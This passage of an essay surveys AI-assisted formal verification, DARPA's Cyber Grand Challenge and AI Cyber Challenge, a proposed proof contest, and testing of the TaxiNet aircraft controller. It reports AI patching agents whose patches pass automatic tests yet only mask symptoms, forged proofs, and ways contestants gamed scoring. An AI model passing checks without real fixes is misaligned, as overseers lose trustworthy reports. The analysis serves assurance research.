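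If such a team verifies 5,000 lines to the same standard, the excess over 420 is a fair measure of what AI and better tools have contributed. The baseline is inexact, but any reasonable choice leaves it far below 5,000. Counting the 9 person-years of tooling reduces it to between 115 and 230 lines, and using the developers' estimate for a second kernel raises it to between 385 and 770.

Using the same standard of proof matters more than the choice of rate. The 11 person-years went into proving full functional correctness. Proving only the absence of memory errors is easier, so comparing that work with seL4 would make the gain from AI look larger than it is.

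### Vericoding in 2025

Experts in formal methods were also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000. Language models could help with the shortages of both labor and expertise, and Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits them unusually well. A model's mistakes do no harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The flaws that researchers found in Lean in 2026 are rare exceptions.

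*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this had progressed. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. If both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and its value must equal the sum of theirs. The model submits a program and proof, and the checker returns any errors. The model has five attempts, or ten for the group of tasks that includes this one.

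The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for many proof steps, whereas in Lean the model has to construct more of the argument itself. The reported success rates are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse.

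| Language | At least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

Part of the gap between the languages comes from the problems. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so the overflow in Bentley's binary search cannot occur there. Verus requires a proof that each result fits in a machine integer. On the big-number tasks, which include the binary addition, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

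Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so by the rule that Matichuk and colleagues found, success on them is weak evidence of success on a kernel. Bursuc and colleagues found that the length of a specification was the poorest predictor of success. This need not contradict the rule, because they counted characters, and a short specification can depend on a great many definitions. They suggest a similar reason, that a simple statement can need a very long proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

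Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models had proved what these specifications required, so a higher success rate would not fix the specifications.

Progress was fast, though not quite as fast as the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year on an older benchmark, where the program already exists and the model only has to help prove it correct. But the 96% combines results from several models. The best single-model score rose from 68% to 89%.

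Work on seL4 itself went less well at first. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove one of the kernel's theorems. Both identified the project but misinterpreted a specialized proof command that seL4's developers use all the time, which caused the failures. According to *PROMISE* (2026), which uses 223 seL4 theorems as a test, these theorems are hard because a prover has to choose from a huge collection of earlier results and keep track of several levels of description at once. *PROMISE* counts a proof only if everything around it still checks afterwards, which is closer to what maintaining seL4 requires.

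A researcher at Galois, the company that designed Ivory for HACMS, found that Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" to direct the work (Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*).

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks.

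Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, short programs that pass random data to part of a library and report any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source projects, and each run covers one input. Anthropic and Theorem turned each of 239 tests into a theorem that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the test). Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked them.

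The theorems are about compiled code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust a compiler. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions. Each program runs as a single thread, contains all the code it needs, including any libraries, and has a fixed amount of memory. The proof also relies on a model of how Linux and the processor behave. The theorems don't cover faulty hardware or the same library compiled for the Intel or Arm chips in most people's computers, although a flaw in the source code would often have shown up in the RISC-V version.

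The property itself is a bigger limitation. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, like the binary search that always reports "not found", and the theorem rules this out only if the fuzz test contains an assertion about the answer. The theorem also covers only the functions that the test calls. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and the comparison with seL4 illustrates this. The seL4 developers proved that their kernel matches a full description of its behavior, while the 239 theorems share one short specification.

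The 123 libraries are also only the successes from a longer list. Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so the number does not measure how often the method works. In some cases Claude patched the code first, so the theorem holds for the patched version.

Even so, no human team had attempted proofs about so much ordinary software. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

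Proof length was a good measure of effort when people had to write and maintain the proofs, but it can't show how much effort AI has saved, because Claude had no reason to be brief. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both put the total at 180 million lines of proof (Keles writes "a billion"). seL4's developers wrote about 18,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 10,000 person-years. But for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions, Claude wrote about 600,000 lines of proof, more than all of seL4's, to prove a much weaker property.

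Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification, but the task was to translate existing Rocq material into Lean and prove the translation faithful. Someone had already decided what to state and how to prove it, and those decisions are a large part of the work of verifying a new system.

Two smaller results from the Anthropic project went beyond crashes to correct behavior. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the interpreter and CPython each ran 1.7 million random programs as a test. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and according to OpenNET, the other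 850 or so were known edge cases.

### Should anyone verify existing code?

In 2017 Fisher and colleagues drew a lesson from the systems in their table: "Don't verify existing code artefacts". They recommended developing a program and its proof together. Otherwise, verifiers have to work out what the code is supposed to do from the source and the documentation. Programmers who know that their code will be verified can also make choices that simplify the proof. The HACMS engineers followed this advice by rewriting the critical parts of the helicopter's software and isolating the old code that they kept.

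The 123 libraries look like a counterexample, since people wrote them over many years with no thought of a proof. AI has certainly weakened the second reason, because awkward code makes a proof longer, but length matters much less when a model writes it. Verifying machine code also helps, because the language a program was written in no longer rules out a proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for Intel-type processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. Language models and human experts worked on the proof together.

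The first reason hardly applied to Anthropic and Theorem's work, since they chose a property that avoids the problem. They didn't have to discover what each library was for, because every programmer wants a library not to crash, and earlier programmers had already put any further requirements into the fuzz tests.

A stronger challenge to the advice came in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, without changing it. The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and no human had to guide the proofs.

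However, humans guided the specifications. The result rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that readers have to trust, two and a half times the length of seL4's code. Signal was also a favorable case, because cryptographers had spent years defining what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. A hospital's scheduling system or a helicopter's mission manager has no such literature. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification, modeling the system and choosing the assumptions.

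The advice therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Verifying existing code now makes sense if someone can state the property without studying the code, either because it is generic or because a community has already agreed on it. If only the programmers know what the software is meant to do, it is still better to write the specification before the program. Another lesson from the HACMS paper, to remove obvious bugs with low-effort tests before attempting a proof, has held up well. OSS-Fuzz had done this for the 123 libraries, and the proofs still uncovered hundreds of bugs.

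### Lines of code in a neural network

Person-years per thousand lines is already a crude measure of effort for ordinary software. RockSalt has 100 lines of code and took up to two person-years, or up to 20 person-years per thousand lines, 18 times seL4's rate. Its proof needs a model of Intel's processor instructions, and that model is no smaller for a short program.

The measure fails completely for a neural network. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it can be very short. If it had 300 lines, proving that it does this arithmetic correctly would take four person-months at seL4's rate. But the theorem would be equally true of a network of random numbers and one trained to steer an aircraft, because training changes the numbers, not the code.

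Counting a network's parameters instead of lines of code doesn't help much, because nobody can state what one parameter is supposed to do when its effect depends on the others. Each line of seL4 has a purpose that its programmer could explain, and the developers could break the proof into thousands of lemmas about particular operations. CompCert took relatively little effort to verify because it was divided into ten separate parts, and a trained network doesn't come with parts of that kind.

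Another difficulty is that the easiest lines of a world model to write may be the most expensive to check. An engineer can type in a few seconds that a vehicle loses six meters per second of speed for every second of braking. Finding out whether this is true on wet gravel with worn tires takes a test track and a lot of driving, and cheaper proofs do not reduce that cost. The HACMS red team could crash a ground vehicle into obstacles because its designers had modeled the brakes badly, and a cheaper proof would have relied on the same bad model.

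## The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

The HACMS red team needed weeks of expert work for each assessment. DARPA has also run two competitions for fully automatic systems that find and repair security flaws in software. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Both used a formula to decide the winner, and neither required a mathematical proof. The competitions let DARPA compare many methods on the same problems, and a similar contest might do this for methods of proving AI systems safe.

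### Programs with known flaws

More than 100 teams entered the first contest, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and 28 took part in the qualifying round on June 3, 2015. The organizers gave each team's machine 131 unfamiliar programs, in compiled form only, and 24 hours to work on them. Each program's author had deliberately included at least one flaw. The machine had to return a repaired version of each program and, if it could, an input that crashed the original. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that the teams found flaws in more than 99 of the programs.

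The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA designed for the contest. DECREE offered programs only seven system calls, or services they could request from the operating system, compared with hundreds in Linux, and it did not let them share memory. Entrants could therefore analyze a program without modeling a full operating system. The organizers also controlled the sources of randomness so that replaying a round would give the same scores.

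Each author supplied a working attack on every planted flaw and a generator that could produce thousands of tests of the program's normal behavior. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by the scoring's designers, describes these tests as in effect a specification that a computer can check. This specification is weak by the standards of formal verification because it covers only the tested cases, but it gave the organizers an answer key before the contest began.

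### A score with three factors

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Price and colleagues therefore multiplied three numbers together, so that a team could not win by excelling at just one of them:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the repaired program failed tests, took more processor time or used more memory. In the qualifying round, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and one of 100% reduced availability to zero. The security score was 0 if the repair stopped none of the program author's attacks, and 2 if it stopped all of them and every attack that rival teams had submitted. The evaluation score was 2 if the machine had also produced a working attack on the original program, and 1 otherwise.

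Finding many flaws was not enough to advance under this formula. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its machine found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94. The firm came ninth, and only seven teams advanced.

In the final, on August 4, 2016, the seven machines defended copies of the same programs against one another for 96 rounds. Each machine could download its rivals' repaired programs, look for remaining flaws and launch attacks. A successful attack either took control of the program, which the machine showed by setting two processor registers to agreed values, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. The authors' attacks no longer counted, because the organizers expected them to stop working after the first repairs. The security score was now 2, or 1 if a rival's attack succeeded. Installing a repair took the program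 offline for one round.

Price and colleagues work out what some simple strategies would earn, leaving the offline round aside.

| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final, against one rival that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

Repairing a program could lower a team's score because the program went offline for a round. The organizers multiplied all scores by 100, so an untouched program earned 200 points a round if nobody broke it and 100 if somebody did. A team that repaired it in advance lost 200 points immediately and saved 100 in each later round in which an attack would have succeeded. The repair raised the team's total only if there were more than two such rounds.

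### Doing nothing would have come third

Mayhem, a machine from the company ForAllSecure, won the Cyber Grand Challenge with 270,042 points. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's published data that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500, enough for third place and ahead of five of the seven finalists. Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

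The calculation assumes that an idle machine would have been harmed only by attacks that succeeded against at least one competitor. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already repaired the program, so 258,500 could be too high. Even so, Mayhem clearly didn't win through superior hacking, since slides from the summer school ISSISP (2017) rank it first in availability but sixth of seven in both attack and defense.

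Leaving programs unrepaired was advantageous because attacks were rare. Competitors broke only 20 of the 82 challenges in the final, so most repairs protected programs that nobody would have broken. Price and colleagues write that keeping the challenge authors' attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to repair. fuzyll makes the same point but still considers the design sound, because it favored machines that could analyze a flaw well enough to both exploit and fix it.

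The teams also found loopholes. Many of the programs were so small that even one extra page of memory would have counted as a large overhead, so the organizers padded them with an embedded PDF file and a pointless calculation. Teams removed the padding and used the room this freed for general-purpose defenses, which the organizers had hoped to discourage. One team added a fake flaw to most of its repairs. The flaw was easy to exploit in ordinary analysis tools but unreachable on the contest's hardware, so rivals wasted attacks on it. Another team ended its attacks with an infinite loop, which used up the victim's processor time and could lower the scores of the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues advise designers to attack their own scoring formula before the contestants do.

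DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in DEF CON's annual hacking contest, which adopted the same format that year. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016) lists Mayhem last. DARPA held no similar contest for seven years.

### Real code with planted flaws

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research. Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, it used real software. The organizers planted flaws in the source code of open-source projects such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. DARPA (2024) reported that competitors in the 2024 semifinal found 22 of 59 planted flaws, patched 15, and also found a real bug in the database SQLite3. Seven of the 42 entrants went on to the final in 2025.

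Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They had access to every finalist's code and the organizers' database. They also had a stake in the contest, since they include members of the winning team and of another finalist, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organize it.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems had to run without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored part had 48 tasks from 24 C or Java projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand so that they could not be in any model's training data. Some tasks had no planted flaw, and a system could score on those only by finding a flaw that was already in the project.

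In some tasks a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In others it had six hours to examine a recent change. It could submit four things:

- an input that made the program crash or misbehave (up to 2 points)
- a patch (up to 6 points)
- a verdict on a warning from a static-analysis tool, which looks for flaws without running the program (up to 1 point)
- a bundle that linked submissions about the same flaw (up to 7 points, with the same number deducted if any link was wrong)

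The contest's name for the crashing input was "proof of vulnerability", although it is a demonstration and not a mathematical proof. The first three kinds of submission lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline.

The organizers then multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. A team that was right 90% of the time lost 0.01% of its points. The organizers chose a lenient formula to leave room for experiments, but it meant that even a team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6%.

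### How the organizers checked a patch

The organizers applied the patch and rebuilt the program. They then ran every triggering input for that flaw, including their own and those from all seven teams, and the patch had to stop all of them. It also had to pass the project's functionality tests. If several valid patches overlapped, the organizers kept the smallest set that fixed all the flaws and counted the rest as inaccurate. In the semifinal, a team had needed its own triggering input to score with a patch, which penalized systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them.

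Such a check can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. To measure how often patches that pass are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws and their triggering inputs to two patching agents: MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from the winning team, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Two experts then read the patches that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%).

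Many of the bad patches treated the symptom rather than the cause. To fix infinite loops, the agents often just added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. In a library that unpacks compressed archives, a flaw let an attacker's archive write files outside the intended folder. One patch prevented this by changing relative links into absolute ones, when it should only have checked where the links led. In an image library, a patch stopped a crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The functionality tests did not detect either change.

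Zhang and colleagues report much lower error rates, 16% and 21%, for the two top-scoring teams. These rates are only roughly comparable because they seem to come from the contest's own accuracy records, which count a duplicate patch as an error and rely on tests rather than expert readers. DARPA's count of patched flaws depends on the same automatic check, so some of those patches may have faults that no test revealed.

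### Language models and fuzzers

Fuzzing was the standard way to find such flaws, and all seven finalists used it. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further random changes to it. This works badly when the flawed code runs only on input in a strict format. If a program first decompresses its input, for example, it rejects almost every randomly changed version.

A language model can read the code, work out what input format it expects and write an input that the code accepts. Most teams had their models write short Python scripts that generated the inputs. In the most elaborate systems, a model first listed suspicious places in the code. One agent then looked for an input that reached a given place, and another altered that input until it triggered the flaw. Five teams also passed the models' inputs to the fuzzer, including those that had failed to trigger a flaw,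 because an input that almost works is a much better starting point than random data.

To estimate how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers alone for 8,906 processor-hours. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have more complicated formats. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that pointed to a recent change, so the models helped most when the task narrowed the search.

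The finalists differed in how far they trusted the models. Team Atlanta, the winner, combined them with many older techniques. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes one called symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that leads to a chosen line of code. Trail of Bits split the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where ordinary tools fell short. Theori let its agents make most decisions. The Fuzzing Brain team, which came fourth, had AI write over 90% of its system's code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

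### 54 found, 43 patched

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Andrew Carney, the program manager, announced these results in August 2025 as 77% and 61% of 70 planted flaws (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The contest's administrator later determined that there had been only 63, so DARPA corrected the percentages to 86% and 68% (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the corrected page still describes it as a share of those "identified". The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

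The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates it tested before anyone reported the findings to the projects' developers. Some turned out not to matter. The developers of Apache POI, a library that reads Office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception, so they don't regard an input that causes one as a security flaw. Other developers had already fixed the problem. Somebody therefore has to investigate each unplanted flaw and decide whether it matters, which isn't necessary for flaws the organizers planted themselves.

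DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. On Carney's slides, however, $152 is the cost of one success of any kind, including a correct verdict on a warning. The figure is also probably too low. If DARPA divided the seven teams' total spending of $359,000 by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes, more than the teams could have achieved without repeats. One team, Lacrosse, submitted over 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. The total spending works out to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, but this overstates the cost of using a single system, because all seven teams were working on the same flaws.

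### Scores that measured reliability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between the teams came from whether their systems kept running.

| Team | Score | Spending | Main trouble in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | Failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | Scored little after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | Scored little after the fourth phase; largest accuracy penalty |
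| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | Wrong settings for its language-model budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | A bug in how it submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | Its central computer ran out of memory |

The most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori was a Wireshark task whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Despite the trouble, Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. These failures happened even though the organizers had held three unscored practice rounds.

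About half the planted flaws were also fairly easy. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34, and either of the simple patching agents could correctly fix about as many. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that did only these two things, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

This is a reasonable outcome for an agency that wants tools people can use on large projects, but a poor one for anyone who wants to know which method works best. A low score could come from a weak method or a full disk, and Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell which, because the organizers had collected data for live scoring and not for later analysis.

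### What general-purpose models changed

Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws in this test, for a total of $120 in model fees. The seven finalists together patched 43 after two years of work. Claude Code's task was easier because it received the inputs that trigger the flaws and ran under laboratory conditions. But it is a general tool, not designed for the contest, and it used a model from February 2025.

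Zhang and colleagues chose such an old model because its training data ended before the organizers wrote the tasks. Sheng and colleagues have built a public leaderboard from the contest's data, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reuses the contest's Java tasks to compare designs. Both are useful, but once the tasks and solutions are public, a new model may have learned them in training, which makes comparisons with newer models harder to interpret.

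Results on other software suggest that general models have improved a lot. In its work on the 123 libraries, for example, Claude found bugs in projects from OSS-Fuzz, the same collection that supplied the contest. Much of the software the finalists built made up for the weaknesses of models in early 2025. A team starting now would probably need less of it, but would still have to handle practical problems such as building Wireshark without running out of disk space.

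The finalists' systems have kept finding flaws too. By Woeste's count, Fuzzing Brain has discovered 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the final, and developers have confirmed 43 of them. *OSS-CRS* (2026), which adapts such systems for everyday use, warns that a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour without spending limits.

### When a contest suits assurance research

Both contests used planted flaws, so the right answers were known. Answers were also easy to check, because a computer can run an input and detect whether the program crashes. Many questions in AI safety lack a known answer, an easy way to check one, or both. Nobody knows whether a large language model would deceive its users in some future situation, and having a panel of experts debate each case would be slow and expensive.

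Even with both conditions met, these contests rewarded systems for finding flaws, not for showing that there were none. In 2025, seven systems searched for 143 hours and missed nine flaws that the organizers knew about. If the same systems had searched ordinary software and found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the software was safe.

The static-analysis warnings in the final show the same problem on a small scale. Five of the 13 warnings were false. Three teams, including the top two, judged warnings mainly by looking for a matching input that triggered a flaw. This could confirm a true warning, but no input can show that a warning is false, so these teams had no way to identify the false ones. Teams that used a language model to judge warnings could give an answer for every one, but one of these teams got three of the 13 wrong and another got four wrong.

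A formal proof could have settled those cases, and checking a proof also takes little compute. A contest could therefore reward teams for proving the absence of flaws, if someone first defined what counts as a flaw. Researchers already hold annual contests for program verifiers and neural-network verifiers, and DARPA's two challenges suggest some ways to extend them.

### A contest in proofs about software

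Suppose the organizers prepare 100 small programs, write a specification for each and plant a violation in half of them. For each program, an entrant submits either an input that makes the program break its specification or a formal proof that no such input exists. A computer runs the input or checks the proof. Only one of the two answers is right for each program, and the organizers know which one for the 50 with planted violations. If an entrant finds a violation in one of the other 50, it is a real discovery, like the 18 in 2025.

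The planted flaws would also test the proof checker and the specification. If the checker accepted a proof that a program with a planted flaw met the specification, either the checker would have a bug or the specification would fail to express what the organizers intended. The forged Lean proofs of 2026 are a reason to test for this. The organizers could pay a separate prize to entrants who report such forgeries instead of using them.

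Another round could test specifications. Entrants would write a formal specification from a plain-English description, and the organizers would check it against a hidden collection of correct and faulty programs. A specification would score one point for each faulty program it excluded, but zero overall if it excluded a correct one. For binary search, the rule that the program reads only legal positions would exclude the version that overflows but not the version that always returns "not found". The faulty programs should come from several authors, because entrants who guessed what kinds of faults the organizers had planted could score well with a specification that missed other kinds.

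### A contest in proofs about a neural controller

For a learned component, the organizers could simulate a cart that drives toward a wall. A neural network reads the cart's distance and speed and decides how hard to brake. The organizers publish the network, the equations that describe how the cart moves, and the range of starting positions and speeds. The specification requires the cart to stop before the wall. To plant a flaw, the organizers further train some of the networks to brake too late from one small range of starting positions and speeds.

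An entrant submits either a starting state that leads to a crash, which the judge checks by running the simulation, or a proof that covers every starting state. One way to build the proof is to divide the starting states into small boxes, each a narrow range of distances and speeds. For each box, the entrant gives a sequence of boxes, one per time step, each containing every state the cart could be in at that step. The judge calculates one step at a time, rounding outward so that arithmetic errors can't make it miss a crash. It confirms that each box leads into the next and that none touches the wall. Checking the proof takes much less computation than finding it, because the entrant has already done the hard part of finding boxes small enough for the calculation to work.

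Two measurements would be too few, because an entrant could find the flaw by brute force. If the dangerous range covers a thousandth of the distances and a thousandth of the speeds, it contains one starting state in a million. A million random simulations would miss it about 37% of the time, but ten million would almost certainly find it. With six measurements and a dangerous range that covers a hundredth of each, the share is one in a trillion, and random testing would almost certainly fail. Adding measurements also makes proofs harder, because dividing each of six measurements into only ten parts gives a million boxes to check.

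Both challenges suggest ways entrants might cheat. Some of the flaws planted in 2025 were backdoors that contained the word "flag", and a system could fix them by deleting them. Extra training might leave similar traces in a network, and an entrant could learn to recognize those without verifying anything. The organizers could prevent this by giving the safe networks the same amount of extra training. If entrants may repair a network as well as judge it, they could submit one that never lets the cart move. To rule this out, the specification would also have to require the cart to come close to the wall within a set time, much as the 2016 formula required a repaired program to keep working.

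The contest would also need to penalize false claims of safety more harshly than in 2025, when a system could be wrong half the time and keep 94% of its points. This matters most if the contest accepts weaker evidence than a full proof, such as a statistical bound on the probability of a crash, because an entrant could then state overly optimistic bounds and hope that nobody found the dangerous range.

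The organizers could not tell from any scoring rule whether the equations describe a real cart. An entrant could receive full marks for a proof even if its equations were as wrong about the brakes as those for the HACMS ground vehicle. To judge the equations, the organizers would have to test a real cart, and they would not know the right answer beforehand.

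## Assured Autonomy: an aircraft that steers by a neural network

The cart in that contest would measure its distance from the wall directly. Many real vehicles have to work out their position from camera images, and nobody has equations for every image a camera might produce. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, planned for 2018 to 2022, paid teams to find out what they could still guarantee about such vehicles.

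### Aims and targets

DARPA asked for proposals in August 2017. It planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months and wanted publicly available tools at the end (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications*, 2017). The program manager, Neema, told bidders in *Assured Autonomy* (2017) that the goal was to guarantee safety properties of learning systems "in adversarial environments". His slides cited a RAND estimate that ordinary testing would take 11 billion miles of driving and 500 years.

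DARPA called its goal "continual assurance". Its web page *Assured Autonomy*, which has the same title as the slides, defines this in two parts. Engineers provide provisional evidence of safety when they design the system. They then keep checking and updating that evidence while the system operates, because a learned component may meet conditions that its training data did not include.

Neema gave bidders some illustrative targets for the final phase. Design tools should handle systems with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components. Runtime monitors should add no more than 10% to the computing load. The number of physical trials needed should fall by a factor of 1,000, from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. None of these targets measures how often the resulting safety argument is right.

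William Martin had taken over the program by May 2022, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a public toolbox, workshops on AI safety and a competition for neural-network verifiers among the program's results.

### TaxiNet and the missing specification

Boeing supplied one of the program's test systems, an experimental aircraft that steers itself along the ground. A neural network called TaxiNet takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is from straight ahead. A short handwritten controller calculates a steering angle from these two estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

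That requirement is easy to write down because it concerns the aircraft's position. But the learned component takes in images, so verifying it alone would require a specification such as "for every image, the estimate is close to the true position". This specification is unusable because most possible images do not correspond to any true position. An image of just 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of gray, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static. The rule should apply only to pictures of a runway, but nobody can define those pixel by pixel. A definition would have to include runways in rain, at dusk and with skid marks, and exclude everything else.

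Even when a picture does show a runway, fog may hide the markings. The same image could then come from several positions, and no network could give the right answer for all of them.

Researchers often prove a more limited property instead, called local robustness. They take one real image and prove that small changes to its pixels cannot change the output much. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that this leaves out changes such as different lighting, which alter many pixels by a large amount. A strip of shadow across the runway is a large change to the pixels, although a human pilot would hardly notice it.

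The teams that worked on TaxiNet therefore kept the requirement about the aircraft's position and looked for a substitute for "every image". They tried a simulator, a second neural network, a table of measured errors, and independent sensors that could stop the aircraft.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the flight simulator X-Plane in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They wrote a short program describing the conditions to test: any time between 6 am and 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain in a third of the runs, and a starting point up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course. Their toolkit, VerifAI, picked conditions from this range, ran the whole system for 30 seconds and recorded how close it came to breaking the requirement. Because many runs began far from the centerline,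 the requirement gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it, and the aircraft had to stay there afterward.

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target gaps in the training data. Random testing still found many failures. In over 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55% of the time and left the runway in 9%.

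The records also showed three patterns of poor performance. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. More puzzlingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they reran those afternoons with shadows switched off in the simulator, the problem disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true values instead of the network's estimates. All of them succeeded, so the controller was not at fault.

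They next trained new versions of the network on images from the simulator, with the same number of images as before.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

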